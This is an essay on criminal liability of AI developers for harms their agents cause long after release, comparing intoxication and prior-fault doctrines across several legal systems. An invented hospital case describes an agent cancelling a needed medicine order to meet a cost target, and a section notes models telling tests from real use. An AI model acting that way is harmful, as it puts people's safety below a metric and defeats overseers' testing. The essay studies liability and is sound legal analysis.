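# Holding AI developers responsible for harm done long after their last decision

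## Why guilt and harm fall at different times when an AI agent acts

Criminal law ties punishment to what a person did and, for most serious crimes, to that person's state of mind at the time. The link between act and state of mind is easy to see when one man stabs another in a quarrel. It is much harder to see with an AI agent, an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as running code or placing orders, with little step-by-step direction. Its developers may have made their last decision about it a year or more before it does any harm, and the harm may occur in a setting that did not exist at the time of that decision. A prosecutor then has to deal with both the earlier act, at which someone may have been at fault, and the harmful event that follows. Lawyers often call these two moments T1 and T2.

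Courts have faced a similar problem with people who get themselves drunk and then hurt somebody without knowing what they are doing. Whether the rules for drunk offenders can apply to a company that trains and releases AI models depends on ordinary criminal law and on how companies build these models.

### Guilty act and guilty mind

A conviction for a serious crime usually requires both a guilty act and a guilty mind. The guilty act, or *actus reus*, is the conduct or outcome that the law forbids, such as taking someone else's coat from a restaurant peg. The guilty mind, or *mens rea*, is the state of mind that makes the person blameworthy. A thief knows that the coat belongs to someone else, but a diner who takes it by mistake thinks it is their own.

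The act has to be voluntary, which excludes reflexes, convulsions and movements during sleep under the *Model Penal Code*, a template that the American Law Institute published in 1962. Many US states have drawn on it. A failure to act counts only where the law imposes a duty to act, such as a parent's duty to feed a child.

Guilty minds come in degrees. Intent covers both aiming at a result and knowing that it will happen. A woman who burns down her house for the insurance money, knowing that her lodger is trapped upstairs, intends his death in this sense even if she would rather he lived. (The Code separates the two as "purposely" and "knowingly", and "knowingly" requires awareness that the result is practically certain.) Recklessness means consciously taking an unjustified risk, and negligence means failing to notice a risk that a reasonable person would have noticed. *Risk Alignment in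 Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) illustrates the difference with a car. Someone who drives knowing that the brakes are bad is reckless, and someone who has never bothered to have them checked is negligent. For both, the Code requires a substantial risk and a gross deviation from what a law-abiding or reasonable person would have done, so everyday carelessness is not enough.

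The fault must also relate to each material element of the offence. Homicide is a result offence, meaning that the law defines it by an outcome, in this case a death. Sloppy product testing can therefore support a homicide conviction only if it amounts to fault about the risk that somebody would die. Drunk driving, by contrast, is a conduct offence, which the driver commits by driving drunk, whether or not anyone gets hurt. If a statute doesn't specify a state of mind, the Code by default requires the prosecutor to prove at least recklessness. In a state that follows this default, a company whose staff never thought about a danger would commit no crime unless the legislature had made negligence sufficient or removed the fault requirement altogether.

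Finally, the act and the state of mind must exist at the same time, which is called the coincidence requirement. Section 20 of California's penal code, which dates from 1872 and is reproduced in Justia's *2021 California Code* (2021), requires "a union, or joint operation of act and intent, or criminal negligence". A man who runs over his neighbour purely by accident and is glad about it afterwards has not committed murder.

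In the 1968 English case *Fagan v Metropolitan Commissioner*, judges interpreted an act broadly to satisfy the rule that a guilty act and a guilty mind must be present together. A police officer told a driver to park, and the driver stopped with a wheel on the officer's foot. The magistrates could not decide whether the driver had done this on purpose, but they agreed that he had deliberately left the wheel there. If the act ended when the car stopped, it might have ended before the driver had a guilty mind. The appeal judges applied the rule but still upheld the conviction, because they treated the pressure of the wheel as an act that was still going on when the driver chose not to move.

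The rule does not require the harm to follow at once. Someone who posts poisoned chocolates is guilty of murder even if asleep when the victim eats them, because they intended to kill when they posted them. A long delay between a company's decision and a death is therefore no defence in itself. The rule concerns what the company's people had in mind when they acted.

### From training data to a working agent

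Developers train an AI model on examples rather than writing its behaviour line by line. The model is a large network of simple computing units, and training adjusts the strengths of the connections between them, which are called the model's weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides the work into six stages, which overlap in practice. Different companies sometimes carry out different stages, so the right-hand column below gives only the usual position.

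| Stage | What happens | Who usually decides |
|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Staff gather, clean and filter text, images and other examples | Developer |
| Pre-training | The model learns general patterns from billions or trillions of examples, over weeks or months | Developer |
| Post-training | Staff refine the model with chosen examples and rewards, and alternate this with tests until the results meet their specifications | Developer |
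| System integration | Engineers join the model to tools, filters, an interface and other software | Developer, deployer or both |
| Release and deployment | The developer offers the model for download or sells access to it, and other organisations put it to use | Developer for the release, deployer for each use |
| Monitoring and updates | Staff collect feedback and correct problems | Whoever controls the running copy |

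The developer trains and releases the model, and the deployer puts it to use in a particular setting. Even in the early stages, a developer can make a decision without controlling its results. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites evidence that the choice of pre-training data greatly affects what a system can do and tends to do, and adds that the size of these datasets makes them hard to curate.

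A model on its own only produces outputs. Engineers turn it into an agent by using code called scaffolding to connect it to tools such as a memory, a web browser or a purchasing account. An agent's deployment context is the set of tools, data, instructions and surroundings it works with after release, and the deployer controls most of it.

The context a model acts in can change while the model stays the same. A model's weights change only when someone trains it further, but anyone with access to the model can attach a new tool to it in an afternoon. Suppose a model produces the line "cancel order 4417" in a test. A tester reads the line and nothing else happens, but if the model were connected to a company's purchasing account, the same line would cancel a real order and the delivery would not arrive.

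Testing before release cannot fully make up for this. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap" in which performance on such tests does not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the real world. Models also now more often distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous capability may go unnoticed. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) says tests may leave out the tools, users, permissions and incentives that determine what a system does outside the test.

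*Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026) puts the point in a formula:

$$R_D(f) - R_B(f) = \sum_a \Gamma_a$$

Here *f* is the model, *R_B* is its performance on the test and *R_D* is its performance in deployment. Each Γ is the part of the difference that comes from one assumption *a* built into the test. The same *f* appears in both terms on the left, so the whole difference comes from assumptions that held in the test and fail in use. This is meant as a rough diagnostic, not an exact calculation, because the size of each part depends on the order in which evaluators relax the assumptions. It is meant to help them rank the assumptions and check the important ones before deployment. For an agent that buys things, one such assumption might be that a cancelled order can always be placed again the next week.

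### The hospital ordering case

An invented case shows how this affects criminal liability. A developer trains an agent to handle purchasing for offices and warehouses. The agent reads stock lists, compares suppliers, and places and cancels orders. The developer's staff test it on simulated purchasing tasks, judge the results good enough, and release it for anyone to download. A software firm later brings out a medicine-ordering system for hospitals. Eighteen months after the agent's release, a hospital installs a copy on its own computers, connects it to the medicine-ordering system, and gives it a monthly cost target. Late in the month, the agent cancels an expensive order, which brings spending back under the target. A patient who needed the medicine within days dies.

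Nobody told the agent to put the budget ahead of the patient. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe this pattern, in which a system pursues the correct goal by bad means, as a pervasive problem for agents that plan. Their example is a self-driving car that drives 30 miles an hour over the speed limit because its passenger hates to be late.

On the day of the death, the developer's staff are working on other products. They send the agent no instructions or updates, and they do not know that the hospital has a copy. They do nothing that day that a court could call a guilty act. Their inaction would count as one only if the law required them to act, for example by tracking how others use the agent.

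The prosecutor cannot charge the agent either. Gless, Silverman and Weigend (2016), in *If Robots Cause Harm, Who Is to Blame?*, argue that robots are unsuitable for punishment, mainly because they cannot conceive of themselves as morally responsible or understand what punishment is for. They were writing about the machines of 2016 and accepted that later ones might reopen the question, but no prosecutor can build a case on that possibility today.

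On the day of the release, the developer acted deliberately, but nobody there wanted a patient to die or knew that one would. Nobody could have pictured the cancelled order in any detail, because the system the agent used to cancel it did not yet exist. Some of the staff may have known something more general, for instance that in tests the agent sometimes dropped useful orders to meet a numerical target. That knowledge might support a charge based on recklessness or negligence if it amounted to fault regarding somebody's death, but it would not support a charge that requires intent.

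The hospital's staff chose both the connection and the cost target, so their decisions were much closer to the death than the developer's. They may well be at fault, but that does not settle whether the developer is also at fault.

The case is harder because the developer released the model's weights and cannot recall copies that other people have already downloaded. If it had instead kept the model on its own servers and sold access, it could have changed or withdrawn the agent at any time, and a prosecutor could argue that leaving it in service was a fresh decision.

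### The responsibility gap

Philosophers had a name for this kind of case long before agents like the one in the hospital existed. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that machines which learn would cause harms for which nobody could justly be held responsible. The argument starts from the condition that people are responsible only if they know the relevant facts and can choose freely among alternatives. With ordinary machines, somebody usually meets that condition. The operator learns from the manual what the machine will do, and so gains control over it and is responsible for the consequences as long as it works as specified. For example, someone who uses a candle properly is responsible if it burns down their house, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

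A machine that rewrites its own rules while in use breaks this arrangement, because nobody can write a manual that predicts what it will do. One of Matthias's examples is a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that the executive misses an important meeting. The operator gave no wrong command, and the manufacturer could not have predicted the behaviour because the lift had changed its own settings since it left the factory. In such cases, Matthias wrote, "nobody has enough control over the machine's actions" to take responsibility for them.

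The hospital agent does not fit this description exactly. Its weights were the same on the day of the death as on the day of release, so the developer cannot argue that the model had changed. The developer could not predict the cancelled order because the agent's surroundings had changed. Matthias wrote that the programmer hands part of the control over the product to the environment, but he thought this especially true of machines that keep learning in use. A responsibility gap that comes from the context alone is probably narrower, since a developer can study a fixed model for as long as it likes before release.

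Lawyers have since restated the problem in legal terms. According to *Operational Agency* (2026), an AI system's autonomous action separates a person so far from the harm that the person lacks the state of mind required by existing rules on liability for another's wrong. Clatterbuck and colleagues doubt that the gap is often real. They argue that agents usually act together with people, and that the people who supervise a joint activity are responsible for it, much as an adult who directs a child in a bank robbery is responsible for the robbery. They hold Google at least partly responsible for a 2016 crash in which one of its self-driving cars hit a bus, because Google's engineers monitored and updated the car and the passenger could not supervise it. This seems right for a company that keeps monitoring its product, but the argument is weaker against the developer in the hospital case, who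 designed the agent and supervised nothing after its release.

Matthias also considered whether statistics could fill the gap and thought they could not, because knowing that 97% of lifts run close to their best performance is no guarantee against errors. This is correct about predicting a single event, but recklessness and negligence are faults about risks, and a known error rate is evidence of a risk. Gless and colleagues take this view. They argue that a person who lets a self-teaching robot loose among people can foresee that it might get out of control, and that this alone may be enough for negligence. But because robots bring large benefits, they would punish only those who neglect reasonable measures to control the danger. Hörnle (2024), in *The Challenges of Human–Robot Interaction for Substantive Criminal Law*, would limit criminal liability further, preferring strict licensing and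 civil compensation to criminal punishment for merely developing and marketing robots that learn.

All of these writers are discussing fault in the decision to release a machine, and Matthias had left room for such fault. In a footnote he granted that a manufacturer might still be responsible for selling such lifts without properly advertising their dangers, but he set this aside as "a different point". When a man drinks until he can no longer form an intention and then injures somebody, criminal courts already look for fault in his earlier drinking, and in some circumstances they convict him on that basis. Like him, the developer made a free choice first and had no control left when the harm came.

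## How criminal law attributes guilt from an earlier act

In 1997 Noa Nadruku, a well-known rugby league player in Australia, became extremely drunk and badly assaulted two women in a Canberra bar. The court acquitted him because it found he had been too drunk to form the intent the charges required. The verdict caused an outcry, but Goldberg, Child and colleagues (2021), in *Prior-fault blame in England and Wales, Germany and the Netherlands*, point out that it followed from the ordinary principle that a court cannot convict someone of a crime when a vital element of it is missing.

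A minority of legal systems leave the matter there. Most let the court look back to the drinking under rules of prior fault, which use blame for an earlier act to establish guilt for a later one. A court can treat the fault in the drinking as if it were the mental element missing from the assault, which is called substituted fault. It can also leave the elements of the crime unchanged and refuse a defence, such as insanity, to someone who culpably brought about the conditions for it. English courts mostly substitute fault when the accused was drunk, and Dutch courts mostly refuse defences.

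### England: drinking as a form of recklessness

Robert Majewski had taken large amounts of drugs and alcohol when he attacked several people in a pub and then the police officers who dealt with him. He said afterwards that he remembered none of it. In *Director of Public Prosecutions v Majewski* (1976), the House of Lords, then England's highest court, upheld his convictions for assault. A person can commit assault recklessly, and Lord Elwyn-Jones held that Majewski's drinking and drug-taking supplied the recklessness needed to convict him. He called it "a reckless course of conduct", in a passage that Dimock (2010) quotes in *What are Intoxicated Offenders Responsible for?*

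The rule covers only offences of basic intent, typically those that a person can commit by being reckless, such as assault and manslaughter. For offences of specific intent, such as murder and theft, the prosecutor must still prove that the accused had the required intent. A man who kills while too drunk to intend death or serious injury is therefore not guilty of murder, but if he did intend either, his drunkenness does not excuse him.

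In *R v Lipman*, reported in 1970, the defendant and his girlfriend took LSD together. He hallucinated that he was fighting snakes at the centre of the earth, and he hit her on the head and crammed part of a bedsheet into her mouth. She died. He had no idea that he was touching a person, so he could not have intended to kill one, and the jury convicted him of manslaughter rather than murder. The Court of Appeal upheld the verdict. Goldberg and colleagues cite the case as authority that the earlier fault, here taking the LSD, can even substitute for voluntary control of one's own body, which criminal law otherwise treats as a minimum requirement.

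The line between offences of specific and basic intent is less clear than it sounds. In English law, sexual assault requires intentional touching, which should make it an offence of specific intent. But in *R v Heard* (2007) the Court of Appeal treated it as one of basic intent, so drunkenness was no answer to the charge.

English courts require rather little fault at the earlier act. The accused must have voluntarily taken a "dangerous" substance, meaning one that is illegal or commonly associated with erratic behaviour, such as alcohol. The accused need not have foreseen that they would attack anyone. In *R v Hardie*, a 1980s case, a man took several of his partner's old Valium tablets to calm himself and then set fire to a wardrobe. The Court of Appeal quashed his conviction because people ordinarily expect a sedative to make them sleepy, and the jury had not considered whether he had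 been reckless in taking it. The jury would not have had to consider recklessness if he had taken alcohol or LSD.

Nadruku would therefore have lost in England. Goldberg and colleagues think that the court would most likely have convicted him of assault occasioning actual bodily harm, even if he had lacked both the state of mind for it and control of his actions. (They object to treating drunkenness as equivalent to recklessness, and whether that can be justified is a separate question.)

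### United States: what the accused would have noticed when sober

The rule on intoxication in section 2.08 of the *Model Penal Code* is narrower than the English one. Intoxication helps the accused only if it negates an element of the offence. A woman too drunk to know that the coat she took belonged to somebody else did not commit theft, because theft requires knowledge or purpose.

Recklessness normally requires awareness of a risk. Under section 2.08, however, if the accused was unaware of the risk because of self-induced intoxication, and would have been aware of it when sober, the unawareness is "immaterial". Suppose a drunk guest drops bottles from a balcony onto a busy pavement without thinking of the people below. The guest would have thought of them when sober, so the court treats the guest as reckless. If the guest instead leans on a railing that has rotted invisibly, and it falls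 on someone, the section does not apply, because the guest would not have noticed the rot when sober either.

Intoxication is self-induced if the accused knowingly took a substance and knew, or ought to have known, that it tends to intoxicate. Exceptions include medicine taken on a doctor's advice. Like English law, the Code does not require the accused to have foreseen any harm to others when taking the substance. However, the rule replaces only proof that the accused was aware of a risk, and the Code still requires conduct that includes a voluntary act.

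US states can adopt harsher rules. Montana barred juries from considering voluntary intoxication when deciding whether the accused had the required mental state, even for deliberate killing. The US Supreme Court upheld that rule 5–4 in *Montana v. Egelhoff* (1996).

American law also uses prior fault to take defences away, and in the 1980s it did so inconsistently. Robinson (1985), in *Causing the Conditions of One's Own Defense*, gives the example of a camper van whose faulty muffler starts a forest fire. The driver burns a firebreak to stop the fire from spreading. A person charged with arson for this could ordinarily plead that it was the lesser evil, but several states withheld that defence from anyone who had contributed to the emergency in any way, even without fault. Under the Model Penal Code, the fault in the earlier act has to match the fault the offence requires. A driver who had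 negligently let the muffler decay would therefore lose the defence against a charge for which negligence is enough, but keep it against a charge that requires intent.

### Germany: a doctrine for planners and an offence for everyone else

A German court examines a charge in three steps. It decides whether the conduct fits the statutory definition of the offence, including the mental element, then whether the conduct was wrongful, and finally whether the accused was to blame for it. Drunkenness usually matters at the last step. Section 20 of the criminal code excuses people if a serious mental disturbance left them unable to appreciate that their act was wrong or to act on that understanding. Severe intoxication can count as such a disturbance. As a rule of thumb, judges consider a complete excuse when blood alcohol is above 0.3 per cent, nearly four times the limit for drivers in England.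 They also look at how the accused behaved, since a heavy drinker may keep some control at that level.

Section 20 alone would let many violent drunks go free. German courts prevent this with *actio libera in causa* ("an act free in its cause"), a doctrine that lets them hold people responsible for acts they could not control if they freely caused that loss of control. The textbook case is a man who wants to kill his rival, drinks to get his courage up, and has lost all self-control by the time he kills him. The prosecutor must prove intent for both the drinking and the killing. German law defines intent more broadly than English law and includes foreseeing a result and accepting that it may happen, so the man need not have had a firm plan. German courts also recognise a negligent form of the doctrine, for people who could have foreseen while drinking that they would commit an offence of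 that kind.

Goldberg and colleagues doubt that Nadruku would fall under either form. He had not planned the assaults, and arguably he could not have foreseen them. A German court would probably excuse him for the assaults themselves and convict him under section 323a, which creates a separate offence of dangerous intoxication. The prosecutor has to prove three things:

- The accused became severely intoxicated, intentionally or negligently.
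- While in that state, the accused committed a wrongful act.
- The court cannot punish that act because the intoxication removed the accused's capacity for guilt, or because the court cannot rule this out.

The offence carries a fine or up to five years in prison, but no more than the maximum for the act committed while drunk. Most German lawyers classify it as an endangerment offence, a crime of creating a risk, so guilt does not require fault regarding the particular harm that follows. Nadruku's crime would be getting himself into a dangerous state. The court could convict him only if the assaults occurred, but the prosecutor would not have to show that he had intended or foreseen them.

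### Why the 1996 ruling treats driving differently from killing

*Actio libera in causa* is hard to reconcile with the text of section 20, which excuses a person who lacks capacity when committing the offence. The killer in the textbook case lacked capacity at that time. No statute contains the doctrine, and article 103 of the German constitution forbids judges to punish beyond what the statutes provide. Some scholars therefore reject the doctrine, while others accept it as an exception to the coincidence requirement. The law tutors Alpmann Schmidt also describe a "tool theory", in which the sober man uses his later drunken self as an instrument, as a criminal might use an unwitting messenger.

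The majority hold that the offence begins earlier than it seems to. A man who drinks in order to kill begins the killing when he picks up the first glass. He is sober at that moment, so his act and intent coincide and no exception is needed.

In 1996 Germany's Federal Court of Justice had to decide whether this reasoning applies to driving offences. *Actio libera in causa bei schlichten Tätigkeitsdelikten*, a teaching case from the Free University of Berlin, describes a similar situation. A man drives his van across Germany towards the Dutch border, stops at a hotel just before it and drinks five litres of beer and an unknown quantity of schnapps. He then weaves along the motorway with 0.35 per cent alcohol in his blood and kills two border officers. With that much alcohol in his blood, he may well have lacked capacity by the time he drove on.

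The court in BGH (1996) refused to apply *actio libera in causa* to the offences of endangering road traffic and driving without a licence. Both are conduct offences, and the conduct is driving. A man drinking beer in a hotel has not begun to drive, even if he intends to drive afterwards, because the word "drive" cannot mean that.

Homicide is a result offence, and the statute doesn't specify how the death must come about. Any act that causes the death can be the guilty act, including one that the accused did hours earlier, so a court can choose the drinking without misusing a word. For negligent killing it does not need the doctrine at all. If the driver should have realised in the hotel that he would drive on drunk and might kill someone, then drinking there was a careless act that led to two deaths, and he did it while he was still responsible for himself. FU Berlin's *Anwendungsbereich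 der actio libera in causa*, a teaching sheet on the doctrine's scope, sorts offences in this way, and the examples here are added:

| Type of offence | Example | Does *actio libera in causa* apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Intentional result offence | Killing someone on purpose | It can |
| Intentional conduct offence | Knowingly driving while unfit | No |
| Negligent result offence | Causing a death by carelessness | Not needed, because ordinary negligence already reaches the earlier act |
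| Negligent conduct offence | Carelessly driving while unfit | No |

The ruling concerned only traffic offences, but Goldberg and colleagues note that it supports a wider criticism, that getting drunk is only preparation, even for a killing. If the man in the textbook case fell asleep on his sofa after the third glass, few people would say that he had attempted murder. This objection seems strong against the intentional form of the doctrine. It matters little for negligent killing, where the drinking need only be the start of a danger. For the developer in the hospital case, a charge of negligently causing death would therefore be easier to tie to the day of release than a charge defined by cancelling an order, which only the agent did.

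### Netherlands: prior fault only takes defences away

Dutch courts would also convict Nadruku of assault, but more directly than English courts would. Intent in Dutch law is largely a legal judgement about conduct and only slightly a finding about psychology. A mental disturbance rules out intent only if the accused had lost all insight into what he was doing and its possible consequences, and Goldberg and colleagues say that drink alone cannot cause this. A Dutch court would find that Nadruku intended the assaults, so it would have no missing intent to make up for and no reason to consider when or why he drank.

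The drinking would matter only if he then claimed an excuse. Dutch law excuses people whom a mental disorder has made non-accountable, which is roughly equivalent to insanity. Ordinary drunkenness hardly ever qualifies, but a psychosis may, including one caused by drugs. If the defendant culpably brought the condition about, the court applies *culpa in causa* ("fault in the cause") and refuses the excuse.

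Two decisions by the Dutch Supreme Court show how the test for that fault has loosened. In 1981, the court refused the excuse to a man who had taken cocaine and heroin together, become psychotic and caused his grandmother's death. It relied partly on the fact that he had suffered bad effects from drugs before and had injected a higher dose when he was already agitated. In 2008, it also refused the excuse to a man who had become psychotic after using cannabis and had then attempted a theft, damaged property and assaulted someone. He had never had such a reaction before, and his lawyers argued that it was unlikely. The court held that he could have known that cannabis carries some risk, and that he did not need to have known of this particular risk.

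### Canada: what a reasonable person would have foreseen

Canada used to follow *Majewski*, sometimes with startling results. Dimock describes a man named Brenton who shared a marijuana cigarette with his landlady after work to help him sleep. He had smoked marijuana before without trouble, but this time he fell into automatism, in which a person acts without conscious control, and assaulted her. The trial judge doubted that he had acted voluntarily but convicted him because he had chosen to smoke.

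In *R. v. Daviault* (1994), the Supreme Court of Canada had allowed such people to be acquitted if they could prove intoxication so extreme that it resembled automatism. Because the case concerned a sexual assault, the ruling caused a public outcry, and within a year Parliament had removed this defence for violent crimes with section 33.1 of the Criminal Code. The old section treated people who harmed others in this state as having departed markedly from the standard of reasonable care, whether or not anyone could have predicted what happened.

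Matthew Brown's case ended this version of the law. In January 2018 he drank alcohol and ate magic mushrooms at a party in Calgary, lost touch with reality, broke into a nearby house and attacked a woman, who suffered permanent injuries. He had no criminal record and no history of mental illness. According to the Supreme Court of Canada's summary of *R. v. Brown* (2022), the judges unanimously held section 33.1 unconstitutional and restored his acquittal. The section allowed a court to convict without proof that the accused had acted voluntarily or had meant to do anything, and it treated an intention to get intoxicated as an intention to commit violence.

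According to the Asper Centre, the government's lawyers had tried to defend the section by arguing that it punished the earlier, voluntary act of becoming extremely intoxicated. But Brown faced a charge of aggravated assault. In the reasons quoted by judges-juges.ca, the court accepted that he might deserve blame for drinking and taking mushrooms, but said this blame could not "ground criminal liability" for the attack.

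The judges left Parliament two ways to respond, as the Standing Senate Committee on Legal and Constitutional Affairs' *Self-Induced Extreme Intoxication and Section 33.1 of the Criminal Code* (2023) explains. Parliament could create a separate offence of criminal intoxication, similar to the German one, or keep the original offence and require proof that both the loss of control and the resulting harm had been reasonably foreseeable. Parliament kept the original offence, and the new section 33.1 came into force within six weeks of the judgment.

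The new text in the Government of Canada's *Criminal Code* (2022) covers offences that involve an assault or other interference with someone's body, so it would not cover damage to property. It applies when extreme intoxication has made the accused unaware of their behaviour or unable to control it consciously. They still commit the offence if all its other elements are present and if, before reaching that state, they "departed markedly from the standard of care expected of a reasonable person" in consuming the substances. To decide whether they did, the court must consider whether there was an objectively foreseeable risk that the substances could cause extreme intoxication and lead the person to harm someone, along with everything else that is relevant, including anything the person did to avoid the risk.

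"Objectively" means that the test is what a reasonable person would have foreseen. Department of Justice Canada's *Questions and Answers* confirms that the accused need not have foreseen anything. The foreseeable risk must include harm to another person, although not the particular harm that occurred. A foreseeable risk of getting very drunk is not enough. Someone who arranged for a sober friend to stay with them and lock the door could point to that precaution.

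In a trial under the section, the accused must first prove extreme intoxication. This takes expert evidence, and alcohol alone will almost never produce such a state, according to Department of Justice Canada's *Changes to section 33.1 of the Criminal Code on self-induced extreme intoxication*. The prosecutor has to prove the marked departure only if the accused succeeds. Such cases are rare. According to figures given to the Senate committee, 187 cases had cited the old section in 27 years, and nobody had won an acquittal through the defence in that time until *Brown* and the cases decided with it.

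Witnesses before the committee disagreed about whether the prosecutor now has to prove foreseeability. Elizabeth Sheehy, a law professor, noted that the judge only has to "consider" it and does not have to find it beyond reasonable doubt. Her colleague Isabel Grant wanted Parliament to delete the passage because she feared that judges would read it as requiring such proof anyway, and that prosecutors could almost never provide it unless the accused had already turned violent on the same drugs. Kent Roach replied that without the passage, the law would again punish people for assault when their only proven fault was negligent intoxication, and the Supreme Court would strike the law down again. Sheehy is right about the wording, but Roach's reading is the safer guide to what courts will require, since the option that the Supreme Court offered Parliament included proof that both risks were foreseeable.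 Roach also thought that judges would expect a reasonable person to be cautious, especially when mixing drugs, so the burden may be lighter than Grant feared.

### Two cases without drink

Courts have also had to decide how to treat sober people who knew they might become dangerous. In *Fain v. Commonwealth* (1879), a man fell asleep in the public room of a Kentucky hotel with a pistol on him. When the porter shook him to wake him, he drew the pistol and shot the porter dead. His lawyers offered evidence that he had walked in his sleep since childhood and often fought people who woke him, as if they were attacking him. The trial judge excluded it, and the jury convicted him of manslaughter.

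Kentucky's highest court reversed the conviction. The judges said they could not punish Fain for the shooting if he had been unconscious when he fired. They thought he deserved some punishment if he knew what he was like on waking, because going to sleep armed in a public place then showed a reckless disregard for other people's safety. But going to sleep armed had hurt nobody by itself, and the judges wrote that "we know of no law under which he can be punished". They did not treat this earlier fault as the cause of the porter's death, although a court that reasoned about negligent killing as German courts now do could have considered doing so.

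*People v. Decina* (1956) went the other way. Emil Decina was driving alone in Buffalo, New York, when he had an epileptic seizure. His car mounted the pavement and killed four children. He was no more in control of the car at that moment than Fain had been of the pistol. New York, however, had a statute against driving in a reckless or culpably negligent manner and thereby killing someone. The state's highest court held that the charge described a crime under that statute, because Decina knew that a seizure could strike at any time and had chosen to drive on a public road with nobody beside him. (It still ordered a new trial, because a doctor had given evidence that should have stayed confidential.)

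The court in *Decina* treated the driving itself as the culpable act. Decina began driving while conscious and aware of the danger, so the guilty act and the guilty mind coincided, and the deaths resulted from that act. The court therefore did not have to substitute anything for a missing state of mind. The *Model Penal Code* is worded in a way that suits this reasoning, because it requires conduct that "includes" a voluntary act and does not require every part of the conduct to be voluntary. Judge Desmond, dissenting in *Decina*, argued that the statute concerned the manner of driving and that an unconscious man does not drive in any manner. He also warned that the majority's reasoning would extend to drivers with diabetes, heart disease or even a tendency to sneezing fits.

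A German case suggests how courts can limit that extension. In BGH (1994), an epileptic driver caused a fatal accident during a seizure. The Federal Court of Justice treated his decision to drive as ordinary negligence, without relying on *actio libera in causa*. It still quashed his conviction because, as Goldberg and colleagues explain, the lower court had not properly examined whether he himself could have foreseen the danger. He had little insight into his illness, his doctor had never warned him, and he had driven for years without trouble.

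### What the law leaves unsettled

Goldberg and colleagues think that these legal systems still lack clear answers to some basic questions, including what entitles a court to look back to an earlier act. In England, the reason is nearly always drink or drugs. A diabetic who skips a meal after an insulin injection and then passes out at the wheel can also be guilty if he foresaw losing control. But a man who carelessly stops taking his antipsychotic medicine and attacks someone in a delusion can still be found not guilty by reason of insanity. German courts have hesitantly extended *actio libera in causa* to outbursts of extreme rage or panic, if the accused could have foreseen and prevented the build-up. Dutch law is open to any culpably caused disorder in theory, but cases without drugs or alcohol are rare.

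It is also unclear what the accused must have foreseen, or should have. In the Dutch cannabis decision, the court required only a general sense that the drug carries risks. A court that required more would still have to decide whether the accused should have foreseen the type of offence or just aggressive behaviour of some sort. Goldberg and colleagues favour the German approach, which requires awareness of at least the type of crime. This seems the better rule when the accused is convicted of that very crime, because otherwise someone who could only have expected to break a window might be convicted of wounding.

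Section 323a requires no culpable link between the earlier act and the harm, except that the accused did the harm while intoxicated. Dutch courts sometimes try to work out whether the illness or the drug-taking came first. In a 2018 case they excused a man with a cocaine dependency because he had been psychotic in the past, although the cocaine had made his condition worse. Goldberg and colleagues doubt that anyone can usually establish which came first, since people prone to psychosis are also more likely to use drugs. In 1992 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England, proposed a new intoxication offence without specifying any link between the two acts.

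The courts also have not fixed how far back they may look for fault. In *R v Taj* (2018), a heavy drug user attacked a man in the deluded belief that he was defending himself. Nobody could prove that he still had drugs in his body, but the English Court of Appeal applied the intoxication rules because it traced the delusion closely to his earlier drug-taking. He was sentenced to 19 years in prison. German courts blame a person for a particular act but not for a way of life. Being an addict is therefore not in itself prior fault, but an alcoholic who knows that he loses control when drunk may be at fault for walking into a situation that could turn violent. This limit requires an identifiable act but does not restrict how much time may pass before the harm. In most of the cases about drink, the harm followed within hours, while the developer in the hospital case released its agent eighteen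 months before the patient died.

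## Whether to blame the later harm or the earlier choice

A court that looks back to an earlier act still has to decide what the person is guilty of. Suppose the drunk guest who dropped bottles from a balcony, without thinking of the people below, hit a passer-by. A judge could convict the guest of recklessly injuring the passer-by and treat the decision to get drunk as a substitute for the missing awareness. The judge could instead treat the drinking as the criminal act, and convict only if the guest was already at fault, when drinking, for the risk that somebody would get hurt. Or the legislature could make it a crime to get dangerously drunk, so that prosecutors wouldn't have to prove any fault about the injury.

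These approaches require different evidence, and the guest is at fault for different things under each. Choosing between them matters even more for a company, because its earlier act is usually something lawful and ordinary, such as releasing a product.

### Letting earlier fault stand in for the missing element

*Majewski* adopted substituted fault, and the Model Penal Code adopted a narrower form of it. The Code's drafters argued that most people know how badly heavy drinking affects their judgement of risk, so someone who drinks heavily anyway is about as blameworthy as someone who takes the later risk sober. They also argued, on practical grounds, that a prosecutor can rarely prove what a particular drinker foresaw while drinking.

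Robinson finds two gaps in this argument. The first is that the Code requires very little fault in becoming intoxicated. Suppose a man smokes a hand-rolled cigarette from a neighbour, thinking it is tobacco when he should have guessed that it might contain something else. He then drives too fast, unaware of the danger because of the drug, and kills a pedestrian. The Code treats him as reckless about the death, although his only earlier fault was carelessness about what he smoked.

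The second gap remains even when someone gets drunk on purpose, because being at fault for becoming incapable is different from being at fault for the eventual crime. One man gives his car keys to a friend and drinks a bottle of whisky at home. Another drinks a bottle in a country pub, with his car outside and no other way home. They are equally drunk, but only the man in the pub is likely to have knowingly risked running somebody over. Hawaii rejected the Code's rule for this reason, and Judge Learned Hand and other members of the drafters' advisory committee had also preferred to let drunkenness disprove recklessness.

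The Code's drafters did not apply a single principle either. Robinson compared five defences in the Code and found that each has a different rule for people who caused the conditions for their own defence.

| Defence | Earlier fault that counts | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Self-defence with deadly force | Provoking the attack in order to kill or seriously injure | The accused loses the defence |
| Lesser evils, such as burning a field to save a town | Recklessness or negligence in bringing about the emergency | The accused loses the defence only for crimes that require no more than that degree of fault |
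| Duress, meaning action under threats | Recklessness or negligence in getting into the situation | Recklessness removes the defence for every crime, negligence only for crimes of negligence |
| Intoxication as an excuse, because the accused could not appreciate the wrong or control the conduct | Negligence about whether the substance intoxicates | The accused loses the defence |
| Intoxication as proof that a mental element was missing | Negligence about whether the substance intoxicates | The accused counts as reckless but can still disprove purpose or knowledge |

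Only the rule on self-defence depends on fault about the eventual crime, while the others depend on fault about getting into the condition. This has some odd results. A man who recklessly gets involved with a violent gang, and then wounds somebody because the gang threatens him, is guilty of intentional wounding. The lesser-evils rule mentions recklessness and negligence but not intention, so if it is read literally, a person who starts a forest fire on purpose keeps a defence that a camper who starts one carelessly loses.

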